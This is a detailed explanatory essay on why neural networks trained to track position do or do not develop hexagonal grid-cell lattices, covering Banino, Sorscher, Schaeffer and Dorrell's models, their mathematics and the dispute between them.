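The network in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory it keeps, replaces or passes on. The LSTM's 128 units fed a separate linear layer of 512 units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The grid-like units appeared in this linear layer, which fed the outputs.

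The network was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of simulated head-direction cells, which respond when the animal faces a particular way. For an animal at position x, the target for place cell i was

cᵢ = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|² / 2σ²)

where μᵢ is the centre of the cell's preferred spot and σ sets its width. The target is highest when the animal is at the centre and falls off smoothly with distance, and dividing by the sum makes all the targets add up to 1. Banino and colleagues also gave the LSTM the correct place-cell and head-direction activity at the start of each walk, so it knew where the animal began.

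After 15 seconds of walking, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) counted as grid-like, with a cutoff of 0.37. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% border cells. When Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times from different random starting weights, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

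In a square arena, the spacings of the grid-like units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each was about 1.5 times the one before, close to the factor of 1.42 in rats. In a circular arena, the spacings formed only two clusters, at 58 and 96 cm, a ratio of 1.66. The match with rats may therefore depend partly on the shape of the arena.

As with Cueva and Wei, the patterns depended on more than the task. During training, Banino and colleagues applied dropout to the linear layer, silencing a random half of its units at every time step so that the network could not rely on any one unit. Without dropout, no regular lattices appeared. The researchers compared dropout to noise in the nervous system and concluded that grid-like patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". "Generic" is debatable for a network that needed dropout and whose targets were already place cells. Sorscher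 and colleagues also point out that the linear units, unlike grid cells in the brain, have no connections back to one another. The LSTM must have been tracking position, and the grid-like units only received the result.

### An agent that took shortcuts

Banino and colleagues then built this network into an agent that navigated virtual mazes from a first-person view. They wanted to test an existing theory that grid cells let an animal calculate the direct line from its position to a remembered goal.

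The agent's vision system gave the grid network an estimate of place and heading only 5% of the time. The rest of the time, the network had to rely on the agent's own movements. A second LSTM chose the actions and learned from rewards. It received the linear layer's current activity and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. The theory predicts that the agent can compare these two patterns to find the direction and distance to the goal.

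Several interventions supported this. When the experimenters replaced the stored pattern with one from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, though no goal was there. When they withheld the pattern, the agent's score fell to roughly that of an ordinary learning agent without a grid network. Silencing the quarter of units in the stored pattern with the highest grid scores harmed performance more than silencing a random quarter that excluded the strongest head-direction units.

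The agent also took shortcuts. In one maze it reached the goal through the only open door, and when the experimenters opened the others it switched to more direct routes. In another, the experimenters kept the corridors nearest the goal closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent had never seen inside them, but it still preferred the shortest one once they opened. An agent that received the true place-cell and head-direction activity instead did not take these shortcuts. In larger mazes with several rooms, the grid agent reached the goal more often than the comparison agents and a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors.

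At the time, Banino and colleagues took these results as support for the view that grid cells are critical for navigating directly to a goal. The experiments show that the linear layer gave the agent useful information about direction and distance. It is less clear whether the hexagonal pattern was responsible, since most units in that layer were not grid-like. One comparison agent had the same grid network but passed on its place-cell and head-direction outputs instead of the linear layer, so the comparison removed the input from all the linear units, not just the grid-like ones. The silencing experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the grid-like units, but units with high grid scores may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much information they carry about position. A stronger test would compare the agent with one whose linear layer was equally informative but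 had no hexagonal maps.

### The comparison with smoothed noise

Later work raised doubts about whether the grid-like units were especially hexagonal. In 2019 Sorscher, Mel and colleagues noted in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* that the patterns in Banino's network varied considerably. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues found that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of random maps.

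To make each random map, they added together waves of many directions and wavelengths, each with a random strength, but left out any wave shorter than 16 pixels. They then cut out a square of 40 by 40 pixels. The resulting maps have smooth, randomly placed high and low areas and encode nothing. They calculated the maps' grid scores in the usual way. A few maps had high scores by chance. A few units in Banino's network also had high scores, and the two sets of scores had indistinguishable distributions.

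Banino and colleagues had also compared their units with random maps, but reached the opposite conclusion. They cut each unit's map into its active spots, scattered these at random, and set the cutoff at the score that 95% of the scattered maps failed to reach. By that standard, chance would produce about 26 grid-like units out of 512, far fewer than the 129 they counted. The two tests probably give different results because scattered spots can land close together, while the hills in smooth noise tend to keep some distance from one another, which makes a rough hexagon more likely. Smooth noise seems the fairer comparison, because the rate maps of a network that tracks position will usually be smooth whether or not they contain a lattice.

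This also weakens the evidence from the 100 retrainings. A large batch of random smooth maps would contain about the same share of high scores every time, so a stable 23% doesn't show that training favours hexagons. But the comparison depends on where Sorscher and colleagues set the limit on short waves. Because it concerns the whole set of units, it also doesn't rule out that some individual units had a real lattice.

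Sorscher and colleagues found another difference from the brain when they removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the training arena. The activity of the network's units usually froze at its boundary values, whereas real grid cells continue their pattern. This counts against the idea that the units provide a general measure of distance. The navigating agent coped with mazes larger than those it had trained in, but it could also see, which may have compensated for the problem.

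Networks trained to track position can produce proper hexagonal grids. Sorscher and colleagues obtained far more regular ones from a simpler recurrent network by preventing its units from having negative activations. They also offered a mathematical explanation, though *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction* (2023) calls it "occasionally suggestive" at best.

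## Why the units form hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues took the idea of forbidding negative activations from an earlier model that did not track position. In that model, described in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues fed the activity of 625 simulated place cells into one output unit while a simulated animal wandered around a box. The unit learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a weight when its input and the output are active together. Under their version of the rule, the weights settle on the first principal component of the inputs, meaning the weighted sum that varies most as the animal moves.

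When the weights could be positive or negative, the unit's map became a roughly square lattice. But most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues also ran the model without negative weights. The lattice became hexagonal, and the mean grid score across about 1,500 simulations rose from 0.30 to 1.07. Their version of the score averages the correlations instead of taking the extremes, so these numbers aren't comparable with other published scores. The weights reached a hexagonal pattern even when they started in a square or striped one.

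Even with nonnegative weights, hexagons appeared only when the inputs averaged zero, for example when each place cell had a ring of negative activity around its preferred spot. Ordinary Gaussian place cells, whose activity fades toward zero with distance from that spot, produced no hexagons.

The unit received the place-cell activity directly, so it never had to compute the animal's position. Hexagonal maps therefore do not by themselves show that a network integrates paths, as Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory explains why networks that do integrate paths also form them.

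### Building the readout target

In each of these tracking networks, a single layer of weights connects the grid-like units to the readout target. However the network works out the animal's position, it needs hidden units whose weighted sums can reproduce the target. Sorscher and colleagues isolated this part of the problem in 2019 and wrote it as minimizing

E = ‖P − GW‖²

P is a table of the target, with a row for each spot on the floor and a column for each simulated place cell. G contains the hidden units' rate maps, one per column, and W contains the output weights, so E is the total squared error.

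For any given set of maps, ordinary least squares supplies the best weights, so the only open question is which maps to use. The theory starts with a single unit whose map is g. If its total squared activity is fixed, the error is smallest when the map makes

gᵀ Σ g, with Σ = PPᵀ,

as large as possible. This amounts to asking for the most accurate target at a given cost in activity.

Σ is the target's correlation matrix. Each entry measures how similar the target is at two spots on the floor. If three place cells should have activities of 1, 0.5 and 0 at one spot and 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at another, the entry for that pair of spots is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1. An eigenvector of Σ is a map that keeps its shape when Σ multiplies it and changes only in size, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. The best map is the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

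Gradient descent on this problem changes the map according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ keeps the total activity in check. Spots with similar targets raise each other's activity, and spots with opposite targets lower it. Every eigenvector in the initial random map grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the leading ones soon dominate. Physicists use equations like this to study how regular patterns form, which is why the authors speak of pattern formation.

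### From plane waves to a ring

If the place cells cover the arena evenly, the similarity between two spots depends only on how far apart they are and in what direction. Multiplying a map by Σ then replaces the value at each spot with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. This makes a plane wave, a pattern of evenly spaced parallel stripes, stronger or weaker but doesn't otherwise change it, so plane waves are the eigenvectors of Σ. In an arena with walls, this is only approximately true. The eigenvalue of each wave is the square of its strength in a single place cell's target map. The network should therefore build its maps from whichever waves are strongest in the target.

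A broad Gaussian target consists mostly of long waves. In a square room, the longest waves that fit run parallel to the walls, and adding a horizontal one to a vertical one gives a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues explain Cueva and Wei's square grids this way. The explanation fits those networks only loosely, because Cueva and Wei used x and y coordinates as their target. The theory assumes that the similarity between the targets at two spots depends only on the displacement between them, but the similarity between two pairs of coordinates also depends on where the spots are in the room.

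A centre-surround target is positive near a place cell's preferred spot and slightly negative in a ring around it. Very long waves are weak in this target because the positive and negative parts cancel, and very short waves are weak because they average out within the centre, so some intermediate wavelength is strongest. Since the target looks the same from every side, waves of that length are equally strong in all directions. Each wave can be drawn as an arrow from a common point, at right angles to the wave's stripes and with a length inversely proportional to its wavelength. The tips of the arrows for the strongest waves then form a ring.

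Any mixture of waves from the ring reproduces the target equally well. When the place fields are small compared with the arena, many of the waves that fit in the arena lie close to the ring, and a typical mixture looks blotchy. Occasionally one looks hexagonal by chance. Sorscher and colleagues think this happened in Banino's network. Its targets were very narrow and had no surround, but Sorscher's group obtained similar blotchy maps when they trained networks on such targets.

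### Calculating the lattice spacing

The target also sets the size of the lattice. A simple centre-surround target is a narrow Gaussian of width σE minus a wider one of width σI, with equal total weight. The strength of a wave in this target is proportional to

exp(−σE²k²/2) − exp(−σI²k²/2)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the position of its peak:

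k² = 2 ln(σI²/σE²) / (σI² − σE²)

Suppose the widths are 0.12 m and 0.24 m. The ratio of their squares is 4, and the difference of their squares is 0.0432 m². So k² is 2 × 1.386 / 0.0432, or about 64, and k is about 8.0 per metre. The strength there is 0.47, compared with 0.26 at half that k and 0.16 at twice it. The best wavelength is 2π/8.0, or about 0.78 m.

In a hexagonal lattice, the crests of each wave run along rows of lattice points, so neighbouring rows are one wavelength apart. The distance between neighbouring points is 2/√3, or about 1.155, times the distance between rows. The lattice spacing is therefore 4π/(√3 k), or about 0.91 m.

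Doubling both widths to 0.24 m and 0.48 m leaves the logarithm unchanged but multiplies the difference of squares by four. This halves k to about 4.0 per metre and doubles the spacing to about 1.81 m. Whenever the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the spacing is about 7.5 times the centre's width. Dordek and colleagues used this two-to-one ratio in their worked analysis, and when they varied the place-field width in simulations, the spacing rose linearly with a slope of about 7.5. The formula doesn't include the simulated animal's speed or the length of its walks.

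### How nonnegative activity picks three waves

The ring leaves a tie between many different mixtures, and the nonnegativity constraint breaks it. To see how, Sorscher and colleagues replaced the strict ban on negative activity with a mild penalty and approximated the penalty by a polynomial:

σ(g) ≈ σ₀ + σ₁g + σ₂g² + σ₃g³

The constant makes no difference to which map is best. The term in g affects only the map's average level, and the term in g² depends only on the total squared activity, which is the same for every candidate, so the choice depends on the cubic term. When the map is written as a sum of waves, only sets of three waves whose arrows add up to zero contribute to that term. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, like the sides of an equilateral triangle. Reversing an arrow doesn't change its stripes, so these are three sets of stripes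 at 60 degrees to one another. Added together in step, they form a hexagonal lattice.

The heights of the patterns show why the constraint favours this combination. Suppose each wave runs from −1 to 1. In the hexagonal sum, all three waves peak together at the lattice points and reach 3, but they never all reach their minimum together, so the lowest value is only −1.5. A square lattice ranges from −2 to 2. The table also gives the lowest value in standard deviations, so that patterns made from different numbers of waves can be compared. Its last column shows how much of the map's squared size remains in the useful waves after adding a constant just large enough to remove all negative values.

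| Pattern | Highest value | Lowest value | Lowest value in standard deviations | Share left in the useful waves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stripes (one wave) | 1 | −1 | −1.41 | 33% |
| Squares (two waves) | 2 | −2 | −2.00 | 20% |
| Hexagons (three waves) | 3 | −1.5 | −1.22 | 40% |

Hexagonal maps put the smallest share into the constant. This advantage shrinks when the map can also contain weaker waves of other lengths, which help fill in the troughs. Dordek and colleagues proved that stripes and squares could then keep at most 50% in the useful waves, and they found a hexagonal map that kept slightly more than 51%. Despite this small margin, the weights in their simulations reliably settled on hexagons.

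The two arguments also rest on different simplifications. Sorscher and colleagues' derivation assumes a weak penalty on negative activity, but their networks allowed none. Dordek and colleagues used the strict constraint but combined algebra with numerical searches, because the full optimization problem is too hard to solve exactly. Neither argument is a complete proof for the networks researchers train, so experiments on those networks are important.

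Besides nonnegativity, any nonlinearity with a substantial cubic term should also produce hexagons, because it treats positive and negative activity differently. In simulations, Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagons with other nonlinearities of this kind, and squares with nonlinearities that treat the two signs alike. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to explain the mixture of square and hexagonal units in its model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The model produced square lattices even in hexagonal environments, so the shape of the room can't be the whole explanation.

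### The same result in three architectures

To test the theory, Sorscher and colleagues trained three different networks. One was a single-layer network like Dordek's, which received no movement input. Another was a copy of Banino's LSTM, and the third was their own simple recurrent network.

With a broad Gaussian target and no constraint, all three networks developed square lattices. A centre-surround target made their maps irregular. When the researchers added a nonnegativity constraint, all three developed regular hexagons. In the simple recurrent network, this meant replacing the tanh function with a rectifier, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Penalising negative activations also produced hexagons.

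The researchers also solved the position-encoding problem without a network or any walks, and measured which waves the solutions contained. Square maps had four peaks, one for each direction along the walls. Irregular maps had peaks scattered around the ring, and hexagonal maps had six peaks, 60 degrees apart. This strongly supports the theory because it confirms the intermediate steps as well as the final shape.

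The agreement between architectures suggests that the target and the constraint determine the lattice, and that the machinery for working out the animal's position matters much less. This makes it harder to argue that path integration explains why grid cells are hexagonal, since the single-layer network produced hexagons without path integration and the recurrent networks produced squares with it. How much the explanation applies to brains depends partly on whether something in the brain provides a centre-surround target, and Dorrell and Whittington point out that nobody has observed place cells with centre-surround responses.

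According to the theory, any stable set of outputs with the same correlations between locations could replace place cells as the target. The mathematics also allows variables other than location. Sorscher and colleagues expected that a network trained to keep track of a sound's pitch and volume would develop the same lattices.

### Tracking beyond the training arena

The activity of Banino's units usually froze outside the training arena, and regular hexagons did not solve this problem. To address it, Sorscher and colleagues used weight decay, a small penalty on the sum of the squared recurrent weights. They trained networks with different penalty strengths, with and without the nonnegativity constraint, and measured tracking error inside and outside the arena, as well as mean grid score.

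The tracking error inside the arena stayed low over a wide range of penalties, then rose sharply once the penalty was too strong for training to succeed. Up to that point, a stronger penalty improved tracking outside the arena. Networks with nonnegative activations had much higher grid scores at every penalty strength, but networks without the nonnegativity constraint also learned to track accurately inside the arena. Accurate tracking therefore didn't require hexagonal units, at least over the short training walks.

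The position-encoding theory doesn't explain why smaller weights help outside the arena. One plausible reason is that a network can use smaller weights if it updates its position the same way everywhere, instead of learning a separate rule for each part of the room. That single rule would then keep working beyond the walls. In the networks with both constraints, the hexagonal pattern continued into the new space, as it does in animals.

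### Why path integration aligns the lattices

The theory of a single unit's map doesn't explain why all the cells in a grid module share one orientation, and models that only encode position usually fail to reproduce this. Dorrell and Whittington report that the lattices in these models fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which experimenters do not see in animals.

The mathematics of Dordek's model shows how the second group can arise. In a version with many output units, each unit learned from what the earlier ones had left unexplained, which pushed it towards waves they had not used. In a square box, every hexagonal set of waves has an equally good counterpart rotated by 90 degrees. Because a hexagonal lattice looks the same after a 60-degree turn, this counterpart looks as if it were rotated by only 30 degrees.

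A rotated lattice is useful for encoding position. A unit whose lattice has a spacing of 0.91 m is equally active at two spots exactly one spacing apart. So is every shifted copy of it, so the activity of a whole module of aligned units doesn't distinguish the two spots. A unit whose lattice is rotated by 30 degrees and peaks at the first spot does distinguish them. If its activity runs from 0 to 1, it is 1 at the first spot but only about 0.07 at the second. Shifted copies of one lattice are thus a poor choice for a network that only has to encode position.

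Path integration, however, requires the current activity and the latest movement to determine the next activity in the same way everywhere. Dorrell and Whittington write this as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every x

where g(x) now stands for the activity of all the units at position x, and W(Δx) is a table of weights that depends only on the movement.

Plane waves make it easy to update the animal's position as it moves. The cosine and sine of a wave's phase are a pair of numbers that show how far the animal is through one cycle of the wave. With k at 8.0 per metre, moving 10 cm straight across the stripes advances the phase by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, wherever the animal started. Rotating the pair by that angle therefore gives the correct update everywhere. Three waves need three pairs, and weighted sums of those six numbers can produce a hexagonal lattice with any shift. A lattice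 rotated by 30 degrees would need three more waves, and so three more pairs to update.

This favours building all the maps from the same few waves, and maps built from the same three waves share their spacing and orientation. Dorrell and Whittington cite a mathematical result that the update rule limits the code to a small number of waves. The argument applies to networks whose weights change with each movement. The simple recurrent network doesn't work that way, but when Sorscher and colleagues trained it on centre-surround targets, it still developed a single module of aligned hexagonal units.

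A closer comparison comes from Pettersen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*. They trained a feedforward network, which has no memory, and a recurrent network that also had to integrate movements. Neither had a place-cell target. Instead, both had to keep the distance between two activity patterns in proportion to the distance between the corresponding spots on the floor, as long as the spots were close together. Both networks developed hexagonal units, but according to Dorrell and Whittington, the lattices were aligned only in the recurrent one. (It also developed striped units, which contributed more to the integrating than the hexagonal ones did.)

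The distance requirement in these networks also favours one ring of waves, without needing a centre-surround target. Dorrell and Whittington calculated how well a single wave would satisfy the requirement. A very long wave barely changes between neighbouring spots, so it can't show how far apart they are, while a very short one makes nearby spots look too different. An intermediate wavelength does best, much as it does with a centre-surround target.

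### Several spacings at once

The existence of several modules is harder to explain. When Dordek and colleagues trained a network with 50 output units, the spacings of its most hexagonal maps formed two groups with a ratio of about 1.4, much as in rats. But there were only two groups, and the researchers say rats have at least five modules.

The ratio also seems to depend more on the simulated box than on the brain. Only certain waves fit into a square box with periodic edges, where an animal that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. The smallest values of k for these waves are in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, and √2 is about 1.41. Sorscher and colleagues found clusters of spacings at these ratios in their own simulations and warned that these clusters could look like a regular series of modules when there isn't one. They doubted that the same effect explains the modules in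 animals.

Dorrell and Whittington trace the difficulty to the linear readout. It computes a weighted sum, which can't recognize the particular combinations of active cells needed to use several modules together, as in the earlier example with spacings of 50 and 70 cm. Training objectives based on linear readouts also keep rewarding greater separation between the activity patterns of places the network already distinguishes well. If an objective stops rewarding this once two patterns are far enough apart, training focuses more on the places the network still confuses, which extra modules help distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerged as the best solution, and both combined such an objective with path integration.

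## Whether the task or the modellers' choices produced the grids

If a network's target and a ban on negative activity determine the shape of its lattice, it isn't clear what the tracking task contributes. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that it contributes very little. In their view, earlier papers presented grids as a natural result of learning to track position, when the grids came from targets the modellers had designed to produce them. Sorscher and colleagues replied within months, and the argument continued until the end of 2023.

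### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete started from code that earlier teams had published. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, and varied most of the choices a modeller has to make, including the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the training algorithm, the starting weights, dropout, weight decay and the readout target. Some networks had to output x and y coordinates, and others the distance and angle from a fixed point. The rest had to output the activity of simulated place cells, either Gaussian or centre-surround. For these, the researchers also varied the width of the place fields, the size and strength of the surround, and the number of firing spots per cell. They couldn't try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids.

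A network passed the tracking test if its position error was below 10 cm, less than a twentieth of the room's width. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. Requiring only one unit was lenient, though the cutoff was stricter than the 0.37 that Banino and colleagues had used. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a summary from Fiete's institution, nearly 90% of the networks learned to track position, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity.

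The 10% depends on how many networks of each kind the researchers trained, so it isn't the chance that a brain, or another system that tracks position, would develop grids. The breakdown by target is more informative. Networks could learn to track position with every type of target, but they did not develop grids when the target was coordinates, distance and angle, or Gaussian place cells. Nearly all the grids came from one particular centre-surround target.

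Cueva and Wei trained networks with coordinate targets, and the networks formed square grids. The sweep does not quite contradict this result, because those networks needed added noise and long pauses, which are not among the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list. But noise and pauses are also additions to the basic task, so the result doesn't support the idea that tracking position is enough to produce grids.

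### Two formulas for one target

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three earlier papers, by Sorscher, Nayebi and their colleagues, described one target in the text and used another in the code. The text gave the activity of a simulated place cell as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height,

exp(−d²/2σE²) − exp(−d²/2σI²)

where d is the distance from the cell's preferred spot, σE is the width of the centre and σI is the width of the surround. The code used a difference of softmaxes, which means that it divided each Gaussian by its total over all the simulated place cells before subtracting.

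This greatly changes the target. Suppose the widths are 12 and 24 cm. With equal heights, the two Gaussians cancel at the preferred spot, and 12 cm away the activity is 0.61 − 0.88 = −0.27. The cell's activity is never above zero. In the softmax version, the wider Gaussian covers about four times the area, so dividing by the total reduces its height to about a quarter of the narrow one's. If the narrow Gaussian still has a height of 1, the activity is 0.75 at the preferred spot, 0.39 at 12 cm and −0.07 at 36 cm, which gives a positive centre with a shallow negative surround.

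Networks trained on the equal-height formula did not form grids. The theory in the last section explains this result, because the strongest component of that target is a constant, which has no pattern. Anyone who followed the published text would therefore have failed to reproduce its result.

By the same reasoning, a plain difference of Gaussians with the right heights should work as well as softmaxes, because it is almost the same function. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of the heights. Outside the range where the theory allows lattices, none appeared, as expected. But inside the range, most networks scored no better than smoothed noise. In a closer search of 1,086 training runs, only one, with a ratio of about 3.6, scored better than the softmax networks. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

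Two nearly identical targets gave surprisingly different results. Training may be extremely sensitive to small differences in the target, or the networks may have differed in some other way that nobody had noticed. Sorscher and colleagues later argued for the second explanation.

### One spacing, chosen in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues kept the softmax target and varied the width of its place fields. Wider place fields gave more widely spaced grids, as the spacing formula implies. The modeller sets the grid spacing by choosing this width, so the spacing in these models is not a prediction about animals.

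Almost every network also developed only one module. The researchers pooled the spacings from networks with different widths, as if each network were one module of a larger system, but the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 seen in rats. Sorscher's group had already written that multiple modules did not emerge from their framework.

### What real place cells look like

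The centre-surround target would be easier to defend if place cells in the brain responded that way. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) compared two of the theory's assumptions with recordings.

One assumption is that the similarity between place-cell activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. To test this, the team took 320 recording sessions from an earlier experiment and, for each session, tabulated how similar the whole population's activity was at every pair of positions. They then calculated how far each table was from the nearest table that satisfied the assumption, and did the same for simulated centre-surround cells, matching the number of cells and positions in each session. The real tables were much further from satisfying the assumption than the simulated ones, a difference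 very unlikely to be due to chance, and the real tables' leading eigenvectors were not periodic. Earlier studies would lead one to expect this, because they found that place cells clustered near walls, landmarks and rewards.

Any real population of place cells will depart somewhat from a mathematical ideal, so it also matters how much irregularity can be present before the grids disappear. In the 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues gave each simulated place cell four firing spots on average, with widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared. Because the researchers changed the number of spots and their widths together, and by a lot, the experiment does not show how much of either change is needed to remove the grids.

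The other assumption concerns the surround, which does not appear in ordinary recordings of place-cell firing. Sorscher and colleagues had suggested that the target might instead be the input to place cells, which can fall below its resting level without the cell firing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore collected published recordings of the voltage inside place cells, and found no dip around the firing spots there either. The theory could still be right if the target is only the part of the input that comes from grid cells, but they knew of no dataset or technique that could test this, so the surround is not much support for the theory.

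### The reply and the rejoinder

In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) treated the failures in the sweep as confirmation of the theory. They wrote that grids appear "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". The theory predicts grids only with suitable targets, so networks with other targets should not form them.

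Sorscher and colleagues also disputed several of the 2022 paper's results. They attributed the apparent need for softmaxes to a normalization error in that paper and rejected its conclusion about place cells with several firing spots. They reported that grids were robust to changes in the width of the place fields, and they released new code in which Gaussian targets gave square lattices.

A year later Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered the reply's points about width and Gaussian targets. The reply had tested widths only from 11 to 13 cm, whereas the critics' original sweep ran from 8 to 20 cm. Because the reply used networks with 4,096 units instead of the original 1,024, the critics repeated their wider sweep with 4,096 units. The grids were still very sensitive to the width.

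The new code for Gaussian targets used a network much like Banino's, including dropout, unlike the simple recurrent networks in Sorscher's earlier papers. When Schaeffer and colleagues lowered the dropout rate or the learning rate, or changed the training algorithm, the lattices disappeared, though the networks could still track position. They then returned to the simple recurrent network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm. The theory predicted lattices for both rectified and tanh units, but neither produced lattices distinguishable from smoothed noise.

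Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the theory's explanation of why grids are hexagonal rather than square. Switching from tanh to rectified units raised the hexagonal scores, as the theory predicts, but it raised the square scores even more, and the same networks contained both kinds of map. They trained their networks 20 times as long as Sorscher's group had, so too little training can't explain the result.

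The main text of the rejoinder does not address the normalization error or the objection about several firing spots. It repeats the poor results for plain differences of Gaussians, which are the results that a normalization error would spoil. That part of the dispute is still open, but it matters less than the amount of argument suggests. Even if the critics made a mistake there, a difference of Gaussians with the right heights is still a centre-surround target, and recordings have not revealed one in the brain.

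On the main question, the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both think that the waves in the target decide whether grids form, and both accept that most targets don't produce them. They largely dispute how to describe the result. The highlights of the paper in which Sorscher and colleagues set out their theory include the sentence "RNNs [recurrent networks] trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", which leaves out the target. The "In brief" note on the same page mentions the centre-surround condition. The critics are right that the highlight is misleading on its own, because most networks that meet its description have no grids, though Sorscher and colleagues are right that their theory had stated the missing condition all along. But "precisely" is too strong, given the square maps and the Gaussian targets that failed.

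### How to get several modules

Neither side's experiments explained why animals have several grid modules. In *Actionable Neural Representations*, Dorrell, Latham and colleagues dropped simulated place cells and optimised a code for position directly. Their results depended critically on how they measured the code's quality.

A simple objective rewards the code for making the activity patterns at distant places as dissimilar as possible, measured by their dot product. If every pattern has the same length, this amounts to rewarding the squared distance between patterns. Dorrell and Whittington call such objectives functionally linear, and say that targets built from centre-surround place cells behave the same way.

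Suppose a code has two pairs of places to distinguish. The patterns for the first pair are only 0.2 apart, so they are easy to confuse, and those for the second pair are 1.0 apart. If a change to the code makes the first two patterns identical and moves the other two to 1.2 apart, the sum of the squared distances rises from 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04 to 0 + 1.44 = 1.44. The linear objective therefore improves, although the animal can no longer tell the first two places apart.

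*Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) instead introduced an objective that Dorrell and Whittington write as

L = ∬ χ(x, x′) exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) dp(x) dp(x′)

Here g(x) is the activity pattern at place x, p reflects how often the animal visits each place, and χ sets how much each pair of places matters. Optimization minimizes L. The exponential is close to 1 for patterns that are nearly the same and close to 0 for patterns much further apart than σ, so moving a well-separated pair even further apart barely lowers L. With σ = 0.4 and equal weights, the change in the example now raises the two pairs' contribution to L from 0.88 + 0.04 = 0.92 to 1.00 + 0.01 = 1.01.

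The nonlinear objective makes it useful to label places with combinations of cells. Ten cells that are each either on or off can label ten places if each place has its own cell, but they have 1,024 possible combinations if places can share cells. Many of these combinations differ by only one or two cells, which is enough for this objective.

Good coding alone does not produce grids, even with this objective. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code with and without the requirement that the animal's movement update the activity in the same way everywhere. In every case, activity could not be negative and there were fewer neurons than places.

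| Objective | Coding position only | Coding position and integrating paths |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing spots | Several grid modules |

Removing individual requirements tests the task's role much better than training another network that develops grids. Removing path integration eliminates the grids, and removing the nonlinear objective leaves only one module. So the task matters, but only in combination with the other requirements.

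Grids also depend on neurons being scarce. Dorrell and Whittington found that place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than places to distinguish. A rat has tens of thousands of grid cells, but it would need a million place cells with one firing spot each to tell apart every 10 cm square in a field 100 m on a side. Scarcity is therefore a reasonable assumption for an animal that ranges widely, though less reasonable for one confined to a small box.

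The critics, Schaeffer and colleagues, also obtained several modules. In 2022 they had guessed that grids would emerge more reliably if training rewarded a code that could label a huge number of places and resist errors. They built such a network the following year and summarized it in their rejoinder. It was trained without position targets. Its weights changed with each movement, its activity could not be negative, and every activity vector had the same length. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the training objective combined the separation term above with two others, one that kept distances between nearby places in proportion and one that kept activity low.

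That is also a long list of choices, made by people who hoped to see grids. But most of the choices have a reason apart from producing the lattice, since an animal needs to distinguish places, neurons can't fire at negative rates and activity uses energy. The softmax target, which did not make tracking more accurate, is harder to justify this way.

### The 2026 review

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed these models in 2026 and concluded that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological constraints. They helped create one of the two models with several modules, so they are not neutral, though they thank Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer for reading drafts.

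Dorrell and Whittington do not think a model fails just because grids appear only within a narrow range of settings, since the brain might use those settings. They consider the centre-surround target a more serious problem. In their reply to reviewers at the journal *eLife*, they added that they had never found the sensitivity to settings "as damning" as the critics did. This seems right, since a theory can be true even if it holds only for certain values. But those values then have to be measured in the brain, and the measurements count against the original models.

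One reviewer made the related objection that a model can support a claim about what grid cells are for if biology has already fixed its settings, or suggest the settings if the function is already certain. In the reviewer's view, modellers who adjust the settings until grids appear and then draw conclusions about the function are trying to do both at once. Dorrell and Whittington rejected this distinction, arguing that every theory has parameters or assumptions and that researchers should judge all of these together by the theory's predictions. This works better when the predictions go beyond the facts the modellers used to choose the theory and its settings.

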